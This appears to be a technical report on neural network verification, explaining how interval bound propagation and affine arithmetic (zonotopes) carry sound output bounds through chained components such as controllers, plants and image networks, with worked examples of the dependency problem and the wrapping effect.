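# Propagating bounds through chained neural network components: interval and affine methods

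## Chained components and what a bound on their output means

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically how a trained network behaves. A proof covers every input in some region, usually infinitely many, while testing covers only the finite number of inputs that are run. Many verification methods use limits on the input to compute bounds that the output cannot exceed. This is harder when the network is part of a larger system, because each part's output is the next part's input, and any slack in the first bound passes into the second.

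Systems of this kind occur wherever a network controls a machine. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, by Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), describes a typical one. At each time step, a sensor measures a robot's state with some noise, a network turns the measurement into a command, and the plant (the physical system under control) moves to a new state, which the sensor then measures. The plant follows a linear equation, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + c + ωₜ, where uₜ is the command and ωₜ is a disturbance of limited size. If the sensor, network and plant each count as one component, ten time steps make a sequence of thirty components. A different case is a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on the annual contest for verification tools. The benchmark joins a generator, which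 produces camera images of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, to a discriminator, a second network that examines those images.

### The chain, the inputs and the property

In symbols, a chain of k components computes

y = fₖ(fₖ₋₁(… f₁(x) …)).

Each f is a network or an ordinary function such as the plant equation above. A single network also has this form because its layers are functions applied in order. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) defines bound propagation as passing limits on the input through the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. The same mathematics therefore applies to a chain of components, where each function can be a whole network instead of a single layer.

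A verification question consists of the chain, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output should have. The set is usually a box, which gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit. In a standard example, used in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the inputs are all greyscale images that differ from a given image by at most 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel, and the property is that an image classifier assigns the same label to all of them. In another example, a network for aircraft collision avoidance should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. For a feedback loop, the property may be that a robot ends in a goal region without entering forbidden regions on the way.

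### Sound bounds

Let X be the input box and f(X) the set of all outputs that the chain can produce from it. The property holds if f(X) lies inside the permitted region. A verifier can rarely compute f(X) exactly, so it computes an overapproximation, which is a set R that contains f(X) and perhaps other values that never occur. A bound is sound when its range contains all of f(X).

Suppose the outputs of a chain range from exactly 2 to 8, and the property to verify is y ≤ 10. The bound [1, 9] is sound and proves the property. The bound [0, 12] is also sound but too loose to prove it, because someone who sees only the bound cannot tell whether the chain can output values above 10. If the property is instead y ≤ 7, it is false, and no sound bound can prove it, however tight, because every sound bound must include 8. The bound [3, 7] would appear to prove it, but is unsound because it excludes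 some of the chain's actual outputs, including 8.

A sound but loose bound can therefore fail to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one. For feedback loops, Everett and colleagues state that whatever holds for the overapproximation also holds for the exact system, and that a tighter overapproximation makes verification less likely to fail on a system that meets its specification. These failures look like violations, and the verifier may even return an apparent counterexample that no input produces. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes these as false alarms.

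Sound bounds remain sound when components are chained. If R₁ contains f₁(X) and R₂ contains f₂(R₁), then every intermediate value that can occur is in R₁ and its image under f₂ is in R₂, so R₂ is a sound enclosure for the two components together. Albarghouthi bounds a whole network this way, using one rule for each kind of operation. R₂ can still be loose, even if the second step is as tight as possible for R₁, because R₂ must also cover the images of points in R₁ that never occur.

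### Linear layers and ReLUs

A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. (Strictly, this is an affine map, but "linear" is the common term.) The exact range of each output on its own is easy to find over a box. The output is largest when every variable with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every variable with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and smallest when these limits are swapped. With x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30], 3x + 2y ranges over [55, 90]. Several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that the usual verification questions about such a network are linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

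The activation functions between layers keep a network from reducing to a single matrix. This report's examples use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a verifier has shown that z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active and returns its input. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and returns zero. In both cases it is stable, and the verifier can treat it as another linear function. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and no single linear function describes it over the whole range because its graph bends at zero.

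The limits l and u are themselves computed bounds. If they are too wide, a ReLU can count as unstable even though its input has the same sign for every allowed network input. Loose bounds early in a chain can therefore make later bounds looser.

### Why exact ranges are costly

Once each unstable ReLU is fixed as either on or off, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the exact range for that case. With n unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a million when n is 20. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the same figure, 2ⁿ, for the worst-case number of branches when a verifier splits on unstable ReLUs one by one.

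It is very likely that no algorithm avoids this growth in general. Katz and colleagues announced in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in that proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

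Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for narrow networks, with at most four neurons per layer, and even when the input and target sets are both boxes. They also study applying one such network repeatedly, as in a control loop. If the number of steps counts towards the size of the problem, the problem stays NP-complete. If the step limit is written in binary, a short description can specify exponentially many steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, a much harder class. With no step limit, it is undecidable. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty grows with depth, or the number of steps, and not with width. Long chains may therefore be hard to analyse, but the proof uses networks built to simulate a Turing machine, and a trained controller may be much easier to analyse.

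Even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). Unless P = NP, every fast method for bounding a network must therefore be badly loose on some networks. One has to measure whether a method is loose on the particular network being analyzed.

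### Complete and incomplete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A verification algorithm is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound but incomplete verifier must also be able to return "unknown" when its bound is too wide to decide whether the property holds.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which search the linear pieces of the network exactly, from incomplete ones, which mostly rely on bound propagation. Bound propagation replaces each layer with a sound overapproximation and does no search. The paper also reports that tools based on bound propagation have won every recent edition of VNN-COMP. These tools combine the two approaches through branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound that is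 quick to compute. If this fails to prove the property, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one case where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. Within each case that ReLU is linear and, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, contributes no error of its own. The verifier then computes new bounds for each case and splits again if the property is still unproven. In the worst case it must check exponentially many cases, so a complete verifier may also fail to give an answer within a time limit.

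Both kinds competed in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that came ninth, searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation alone. It returns "unsat" if the bounds suffice and "unknown" if they do not. The contest writes each property as a description of its violation, so "unsat" means that no allowed input violates it. Under the contest's scoring, a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one: a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150.

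An entry called SobolBox, by contrast, runs the network on sampled inputs and refines the most extreme outputs by optimization, which yields a range that lies inside the true one. This is good at finding violations but cannot rule them out, so the resulting proofs are "high-confidence but unsound", according to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

### The dependency problem

The simplest way to obtain a sound bound is interval arithmetic, which applies each operation to ranges instead of numbers. To subtract one range from another, it takes the smallest possible difference as the lower limit and the largest as the upper. For x in [−1, 1] this gives

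x − x ∈ [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2],

although x − x is always zero. The result would be exact for x − y with two unrelated variables. Interval arithmetic keeps no record that both ranges belong to the same x, and so it allows for the first to be 1 while the second is −1. This looseness, which arises when a method treats quantities that share an input as independent, is the dependency problem.

Networks often produce less obvious versions of x − x, because every output of a component depends on the same inputs and the next component adds and subtracts those outputs. Bounds on chained components also grow through the related wrapping effect, which comes from enclosing a rotated or sheared set in a new box at every step.

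### A running example

The following chain has two components and is small enough to work out by hand. Its input is a single number x in [−1, 1].

- Component 1 outputs a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x).
- Component 2 outputs s = a + b and d = a − b.

Both ReLUs are unstable, since x and −x each range over [−1, 1]. Two unstable ReLUs allow four combinations of on and off, but "both on" and "both off" are possible only at x = 0, which leaves the two cases where one ReLU is on and the other is off.

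| Input | a | b | s = a + b | d = a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | x | x |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | −x | −x | x |

In both rows, s equals |x| and d equals x, so the exact ranges are s ∈ [0, 1] and d ∈ [−1, 1]. No sound bound can be narrower, because the chain attains all four limits. The value of s is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and the value of d is −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. Any extra width in a computed bound is due to the method.

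The example is hard for a method that doesn't track how a and b are related. Each ranges over [0, 1], but they are never both positive. On a plot of a against b, the reachable points form two edges of the unit square, which meet at the origin. The corner a = b = 1 satisfies both bounds, but no x produces it. Component 2 recovers the original input, so a method that tracked every relation would find that d = x.

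*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* uses this construction in a proof of hardness. The paper adds up terms of the form ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) to build an output that no purely linear network can compute, one that is zero exactly where several linear conditions all hold and positive everywhere else.

### What to carry, and how to organise the work

A verifier can describe the possible values in a chain with a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. It can also use linear expressions, which write each quantity in terms of the chain's input or symbols shared by several quantities, with some allowance for error at unstable ReLUs. The verifier converts these expressions to numerical limits at the end of the chain, and sometimes between components, in a step called concretization.

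One must also choose whether to bound the components one at a time or together. Sequential verification, which some sources call recursive or concrete, bounds the first component, passes the resulting set to the second as its allowed inputs, and continues to the end of the chain. Everett and colleagues do this across time steps, enclosing the states that the system can reach after one step and starting the next step from that enclosure. Joint verification, which some sources call one-shot or symbolic, composes the components into a single model and bounds it from the original input. The contest takes this approach when it presents the generator and discriminator as one network. Both approaches work with either description of the set. A sequential verifier can pass linear expressions between components, and a joint verifier can propagate boxes through the composed model.

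## Propagating boxes with interval arithmetic, and how they widen

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic to a network one layer at a time, passing only a box from each layer to the next. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods.

### The procedure

For a linear layer, it is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, where l and u are the vectors of lower and upper limits. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the step for a layer Wx + b as

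μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The signs of the weights matter for the centre but not for the radius, because multiplying a range by −2 makes it twice as wide, just as multiplying by 2 does. For x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30], the centres are 7.5 and 25 and the radii 2.5 and 5. The expression 3x − 2y then has centre 22.5 − 50 = −27.5 and radius 7.5 + 10 = 17.5, so its range is [−45, −10].

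One can also work with the endpoints directly. The lower limit is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, and the upper limit swaps l and u. This gives the same box but takes four matrix multiplications instead of two.

Activation functions are easier to handle with endpoints. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so such a function h maps the range [l, u] to [h(l), h(u)]. Gowal and colleagues switch between the two descriptions from layer to layer, because converting takes little computation compared with a matrix multiplication.

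A component that is an ordinary function needs a rule for each of its operations. For instance, Albarghouthi multiplies two ranges by computing all four products of their endpoints and keeping the smallest and the largest. For [−1, 1] times [−3, −2], the products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the result is [−3, 3].

If the model of the plant is itself a network, the layer rules are enough to propagate a box through it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, combine a box of states and a box of commands into one input box and propagate it to a box that contains every possible next state. They use this output box as a filter. If it does not overlap a target region, no command can bring the system there in one step, and the algorithm skips a slower optimization. A loose box lets more cases through the filter, which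 takes more time but does not make the answer wrong.

According to Gowal and colleagues, IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network. The method stores two numbers per neuron, and the verifier can discard a layer's box as soon as it has computed the next one. The total computation for a chain is the sum of the computation for each component.

### The running example

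In the running example, x lies in [−1, 1], so x and −x both have centre 0 and radius 1. Applying ReLU to the endpoints gives a ∈ [0, 1] and b ∈ [0, 1], each with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. Component 2 then produces:

| Output | Centre | Radius | IBP range | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = a + b | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| d = a − b | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

The computed range for s is twice as wide as the true range, while the range for d is exact. The upper limit of s comes from the corner a = b = 1, which no input produces. The limits of d come from the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 produce. Whether the box for a and b gives an exact range for an output therefore depends on the signs of the next component's weights.

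An exact range for each output can still lead to a loose result later. Suppose a third component computes s − d. From the two IBP ranges, the verifier obtains [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3]. But s − d = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, so the box for b gives the exact range, [0, 2]. The verifier can avoid this looseness by multiplying the two linear maps before it computes a box. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier, where they merge the property with the last linear layer instead of bounding each class score separately. This is possible wherever one component ends with a linear layer and the next begins with one.

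No such merging is possible across an unstable ReLU. For a single ReLU the output range is exact, but the box loses the relation between the input z and the output ReLU(z), so it allows every pair of values in a rectangle. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can prevent a proof, using a small network with inputs in [−1, 1]². The second class score minus the first never exceeds −0.3, so the network always chooses the first class. IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6 for this difference, so it cannot prove that the first class is always chosen.

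### The wrapping effect

The cost of using a box at every stage is clearest in a chain of rotations. Take the square of points (x, y) with both coordinates in [−1, 1], and rotate it by 45 degrees:

u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2.

All entries of |W| are 1/√2, so the radius of each coordinate grows from 1 to 2/√2 = √2. This gives the smallest box that contains the rotated square, since the square is now a diamond with corners at distance √2 from the centre. However, the box has twice the area of the diamond, and the next rotation acts on the whole box, including the four corner regions outside the diamond.

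A second rotation gives (u − v)/√2 = −y and (u + v)/√2 = x, which both range over [−1, 1]. IBP returns [−2, 2] for each because it treats u and v as independent. The wrapping effect is thus the dependency problem in geometric form, since the empty corners of the box are the combinations of u and v that cannot occur together.

| Rotations by 45° | Radius of the smallest true box | Radius from IBP |
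|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

Eight rotations return every point to where it started, yet the computed box is 16 times as wide as it needs to be in each direction.

The growth also depends on how the full turn is divided. A rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees multiplies the radius by cos θ + sin θ. Four rotations by 90 degrees cause no growth, because each one maps a box onto a box. Thirty-six rotations by 10 degrees multiply the radius by about 199, and as the steps get smaller the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) describes the same behaviour in rigorous solvers for differential equations, where the overestimation grows as the time step shrinks. In a control loop, a finer time step can therefore loosen an interval bound over the same stretch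 of time.

### Growth through random orthogonal layers

Krukowski and colleagues calculate how fast boxes grow when the layers are random orthogonal maps in n dimensions. An orthogonal map preserves lengths and angles, as rotations and reflections do. Each row of its matrix is a vector of length 1, and for a random map this vector points in a uniformly random direction. If every input has radius 1, an output's radius is the sum of the absolute values of the n entries in its row. These average about √(2/(πn)), so the radius is about √(2n/π). The largest possible radius is √n, when all entries have the same absolute value, so a random map causes about 80% of the largest possible growth.

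IBP incurs this factor at every layer, and after k layers its radius is about

(√(2n/π))ᵏ.

A composition of orthogonal maps is itself orthogonal, so the smallest box around the true output has a radius of about √(2n/π) however many layers there are. For n = 100 this radius is about 8, while IBP gives a radius of about 32,000 after five layers. The IBP box is then about 4,000 times too wide, and each further layer multiplies that ratio by about 8.

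The theorem covers random linear isometries (maps that preserve length), and its approximation improves as n grows. Krukowski and colleagues chose isometries because orthogonal matrices are a natural starting point for training deep networks. The theorem does not cover ReLUs or trained weights. A ReLU can shrink a box by cutting off its negative part, as it does in the running example, and small weights also shrink it. Even some orthogonal maps cause no growth, such as those that only reorder the coordinates. The theorem proves that exponential looseness can arise without any nonlinearity, but it does not predict the width of a bound on a particular trained network.

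Work on ReLU networks describes a similar tendency. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the widening of interval boxes with depth to the missing relations between neurons. To reduce it, the paper bounds each layer in more directions than the coordinate axes, including those to which the next weight matrix is most sensitive. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also finds that weak bounds compound from layer to layer. It describes finding each neuron's limits by solving an optimization problem, which can account for dependencies but requires far more computation than a matrix multiplication. Affine forms prevent the widening in linear layers because they record how the variables depend on each other.

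### When boxes are exact

Mao and colleagues work out when IBP loses nothing in a deep linear network, which has several linear layers and no activation functions. Let ε be the vector of input radii. The smallest box around the output and the box from IBP have the same centre, but their radii are

|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε for the smallest box, and |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε for IBP.

The only difference is the order of the operations. Multiplying the matrices first means positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP prevents this by taking absolute values at every layer.

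Each entry of the product W_L ⋯ W₁ is a sum over paths from one input to one output. Each path passes through one neuron in each layer and contributes the product of its weights. With two layers, IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all nonzero contributions from the paths between them have the same sign. With more layers the conditions become stricter, because the contributions of more paths must have the same sign.

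Non-negative weights satisfy the condition at any depth. If the activation functions are also non-decreasing, the network is non-decreasing in every input, so its outputs are smallest at the lower corner of the input box and largest at the upper corner. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds networks this way by using |W| in place of W in every linear layer. IBP then only needs to evaluate each layer at the two endpoints. However, according to Mao and colleagues, non-negative weights reduce a network's performance and greatly restrict what it can represent.

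Allowing negative weights helps only to a limited extent. Mao and colleagues consider two layers whose product is a d × d matrix, with no zeros in either layer or in the product. If IBP is exact, only 2d − 1 entries of the product can have freely chosen signs, for example those in one row and one column, and these determine the other signs. For d = 100, that is 199 of 10,000 signs. The 45-degree rotation in two dimensions violates this condition because its matrix has three positive entries and one negative, so IBP is always loose for two layers that together perform this rotation and have no zero weights.

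### Measuring tightness

For networks that do not meet the exactness condition, Mao and colleagues define the tightness τ of a bound as the radius of the smallest true box divided by the radius from IBP. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value of 0.01 means its box is 100 times too wide. In the running example, τ is 0.5 for s and 1 for d. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both radii by the same factor, so τ stays the same. A chain with wide output ranges can therefore still have a tight bound if its true outputs vary widely.

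They then calculate the expected tightness before training, when the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. For two linear layers joined by d neurons, it is approximately √(π/(2d)). This is the reciprocal of the factor √(2n/π) that Krukowski and colleagues derive for orthogonal maps. For d = 500, the width of the second-to-last layer in a popular image network, the tightness is about 0.056, so the box is about 18 times too wide.

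Depth reduces tightness more than width does. The expected tightness of L layers is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest internal width, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. The proof groups the layers into pairs and counts one loss per pair, so the actual loss may be larger. For ten linear layers of width 500, the formula gives a box at least 1.8 million times as wide as it needs to be. Widening the layers reduces tightness only in proportion to the square root of their width.

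ReLUs reduce the effect slightly. With two layers and inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, half of the ReLUs are off on average. This removes half of the paths and raises the expected tightness by a factor of √2. In simulations with a small fully connected network, Mao and colleagues measured a factor of 1.417, compared with the predicted 1.414. They also observed that tightness falls exponentially with depth in untrained ReLU networks, as it does in linear ones.

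For a ReLU network, however, they measure tightness around a single input, with a box so small that no ReLU is unstable. This can miss looseness that appears over a wider box. In the running example, only a is active near x = 0.5, so each output has a single path and the local tightness is 1 for both. Over the whole input range [−1, 1], both ReLUs are unstable and the bound on s is twice as wide as it needs to be. On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found that the local measure's average error against the exact value was below 0.5% for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and 2.2% for changes of 0.1. In the settings that researchers usually study, only about 1% of neurons are unstable. A component late in a chain may receive a much wider box, and the local measure is then less reliable.

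### Training with interval bounds

Networks can be trained so that IBP works well on them, as Gowal and colleagues do for image classifiers. At each training step, they propagate a box of perturbed images through the network and construct the worst case that the output box allows, with the correct class's score at its lower limit and every other class's score at its upper limit. The training loss combines the ordinary error with the error in this worst case. Training is unstable if the full perturbation is present from the start, so they begin with a box of size zero and gradually increase both its size and the worst-case error's share of the loss.

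On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this method reduced the verified error rate from 78.22% to 67.96% for perturbations of 8/255 per colour value. The verified error rate is the share of test images for which the verifier cannot prove the classification correct under every allowed perturbation. Gowal and colleagues calculated these rates with an exact solver, so the gain does not depend on using IBP for the final proof. They conclude that networks adapt to make a loose method's bounds much tighter.

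Mao and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Under simplifying assumptions about a linear network, they prove that the interval term in the loss pushes the weights towards greater tightness. In their experiments, tightness reached 0.98 with sufficiently large training boxes. Tightness came at the expense of accuracy, as their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255 show:

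| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: perturbed images from a search, no bounds | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R: interval bounds as a small additional term | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR: IBP on small boxes inside the allowed region | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP on the whole region | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. It was highest for IBP-R, although IBP bounds on a network trained this way are about 30 times too wide. Both the accuracy and the certified accuracy for IBP-R come from earlier work, which certified its networks by branch and bound, a method that does not need tight boxes. At the larger perturbation of 8/255, SABR (31.2%) and IBP (31.0%) were ahead of IBP-R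 (27.9%). Someone who plans to verify a network with IBP alone has much more reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

Researchers still divide the work in this way. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for certified training (training that uses computed bounds) are based on IBP. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that researchers prefer IBP for certified training because it makes the training problem easier to optimize, whereas complete verifiers use tighter bounds.

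Width and depth also affect how well networks can be certified after interval training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and found that the share of training images certified by IBP rose up to seven layers and then fell. The share kept rising with width, but by smaller amounts. A theorem on narrow layers suggests why width helps. Suppose that one layer compresses a large input to k numbers and the next expands them again, with random orthogonal directions, and that the data has only k dimensions. The two layers return every data point unchanged but enlarge a box around it. The smallest box containing all the true outputs grows by a factor of about √(2k/π), and the IBP box by about 2k/π. For k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. A narrow component can therefore widen boxes considerably even if it loses no information about the data.

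Mao and colleagues study single networks, but their condition for exactness also shows why tight components need not make a tight chain. Exactness depends on whether contributions have the same sign along whole paths, including the part in the next component. In the running example, IBP finds the smallest possible box for the outputs of component 1, and it gives exact output ranges on any box for component 2, which is a single linear layer. The chain's range for s is still twice as wide as the exact range. Training a perception network and a controller separately with interval bounds therefore does not guarantee a tight box at the end of the chain. To train for that directly, the loss would have to include the bound on the chain's final output.

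## Carrying affine forms forward through the chain

Affine arithmetic keeps the linear part of the relations between quantities that a box discards. It writes each quantity in the chain as a weighted sum of the same symbols, and the verifier carries these sums forward from the input, as it does with boxes.

### Affine forms and zonotopes

An affine form for a quantity z is

z = c₀ + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_q e_q,

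where c₀ is the centre value and each noise symbol eᵢ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The range of z is c₀ ± (|c₁| + … + |c_q|), since each symbol can move z up or down by at most the size of its coefficient. A variable in [3, 7], for instance, has the form 5 + 2e₁. If the chain's input is a box, the verifier gives each input variable a symbol of its own in this way. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes the same conversion as a fallback for other input sets: enclose the set in a box, then turn the box into affine forms.

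Two affine forms that share a symbol describe related quantities. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, with x, y and z all in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and obtains [−5, 9] for A + B. Affine arithmetic adds the coefficients, so x and y cancel, leaving 2 + z, whose exact range is [1, 3].

Several affine forms with the same symbols describe a zonotope, the set of all points the forms produce as the symbols vary. The verifier stores it as a centre vector c and a matrix G, with one row per variable and one column per symbol. In two dimensions, a zonotope is usually a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A box is a zonotope in which no two variables share a symbol.

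### Why linear layers are exact

A linear layer Wx + b turns a zonotope with centre c and matrix G into one with centre Wc + b and matrix WG. The result is exact because a linear function of an affine form is another affine form in the same symbols. After L linear layers the matrix is W_L ⋯ W₁G. The verifier takes absolute values only once, when it computes a range, so it obtains the smallest possible box for a deep linear network.

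With affine forms, the chain of 45-degree rotations that made IBP's box 16 times too wide causes no such growth. The coordinates start as x = e₁ and y = e₂, and after eight rotations their forms are e₁ and e₂ again.

Cancellation is especially important in a control loop, where the plant combines the state with a command computed from that state. Suppose a controller outputs u = −0.5x and the plant moves to x′ = x + u. If the verifier passes boxes, x ∈ [−1, 1] gives u ∈ [−0.5, 0.5] and x′ ∈ [−1.5, 1.5]. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten, so the verifier cannot prove that the loop is stable. With affine forms, x = e₁ gives u = −0.5e₁ and x′ = 0.5e₁, so the range halves at every step and is about ±0.001 after ten.

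A verifier can also bound a linear property without computing a box first. *From Points to Sets* (2026) explains that the exact minimum of a linear function over a zonotope is its value at the centre minus the sum of the absolute changes from each column of G. To show that one class score always exceeds another, the verifier can therefore bound the difference between their affine forms, in which shared symbols cancel.

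### The ReLU step

A stable ReLU either leaves an affine form unchanged or replaces it with zero. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the unknown position between them.

Let the input z lie in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) joins the two ends of the graph. Its slope is λ = u/(u − l) and its equation is λ(z − l). The graph never rises above this line. The parallel line through the origin, λz, never rises above the graph, because λz is negative when z is negative and smaller than z when z is positive. The vertical distance between the two lines is −λl. The verifier takes the line halfway between them and lets the new symbol move the output up or down by half the distance:

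ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe_new, with μ = −λl/2.

For every z in the range, the equation holds for some e_new in [−1, 1]. Since z stands for an affine form, the output keeps each of z's coefficients, multiplied by λ.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues prove in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) that this parallelogram has the smallest area of any with two vertical sides that encloses the graph. For a slope t below λ, the area is (1 − t)u(u − l), which decreases as t increases. Above λ, the area is −tl(u − l), which increases with t. The minimum is therefore at t = λ, where the area is −ul. A slope of zero gives the rectangle that IBP uses. For an input in [−1, 1], the rectangle has area 2 and the smallest parallelogram has area 1.

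Minimizing the area at each neuron does not necessarily give the tightest bound at the end of the chain. An alternative is to minimize the volume of the whole zonotope, but Singh and colleagues reject this because it takes too much computation. It would also prevent the verifier from processing each neuron separately. Krukowski and colleagues use a formula that gives a slope of λ², which they chose because it produced reasonably small overestimation in their experiments.

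### The running example

In the running example, the input x ranges over [−1, 1] and can serve as its own noise symbol. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Component 1 produces

a = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and b = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

Component 2 adds and subtracts these forms:

s = a + b = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ ∈ [0, 1],

d = a − b = x + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ ∈ [−1.5, 1.5].

The range for s is exact because x cancels. The range for d is 1.5 times as wide as the true range, [−1, 1], which IBP finds. The extra width comes from the approximation errors e₁ and e₂. Both equal 2|x| − 1 for every input, so they should cancel in d, but affine arithmetic gives them separate symbols and allows e₁ = 1 together with e₂ = −1. The dependency problem therefore remains for the nonlinear part of each relation.

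The form for a alone ranges over [−0.5, 1], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The parallelogram therefore includes negative outputs that the box excludes, even though the parallelogram has the smaller area. Albarghouthi, who works through the same step, calls the two shapes incomparable for this reason.

Other slopes give results between these two:

| Slope | Range of a | Range of s | Range of d |
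|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as IBP) | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.25 (λ²) | [−0.25, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−1.25, 1.25] |
| 0.5 (λ) | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Exact range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |

A steeper slope keeps more of the dependence on x. This tightens the bounds on s, where x cancels, and loosens those on d, where the two x terms add.

Neither boxes nor affine forms always give the tighter bound, but a verifier can compute both and intersect the results. Since both ranges are sound, the true values must lie in their overlap. Here the overlaps are [0, 1] for s and [−1, 1] for d, and both are exact. Running IBP as well adds little to the total time.

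Intersecting the ranges inside the chain can also help later components. Suppose the next component applies a ReLU to a. Given only the affine range [−0.5, 1], the verifier would treat this ReLU as unstable and add another symbol and more error, but the box [0, 1] shows that it is stable. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) develops a ReLU step that uses a zonotope and a box together and improves on the step by Singh and colleagues. The improvement is very minor when the boxes come from IBP, according to the paper, so a verifier may need tighter boxes from another method to gain much.

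### Smooth functions and products

For other nonlinear functions, the verifier also uses a linear approximation plus a new symbol that covers the largest remaining error. For sigmoid and tanh, Singh and colleagues take the smaller of the slopes at l and u, which keeps the output range exact. *From Points to Sets* uses the slope of the line joining the endpoints of the graph. For tanh on [−1, 1], the two choices compare as follows:

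| Choice of slope | Slope | Weight of the new symbol | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller endpoint slope | 0.42 | 0.34 | [−0.76, 0.76] |
| Line joining the endpoints | 0.76 | 0.08 | [−0.84, 0.84] |

The line joining the endpoints follows the function more closely, but its output range is slightly too wide. Either choice may give tighter bounds after a later component, as with the choice of slope when bounding a ReLU.

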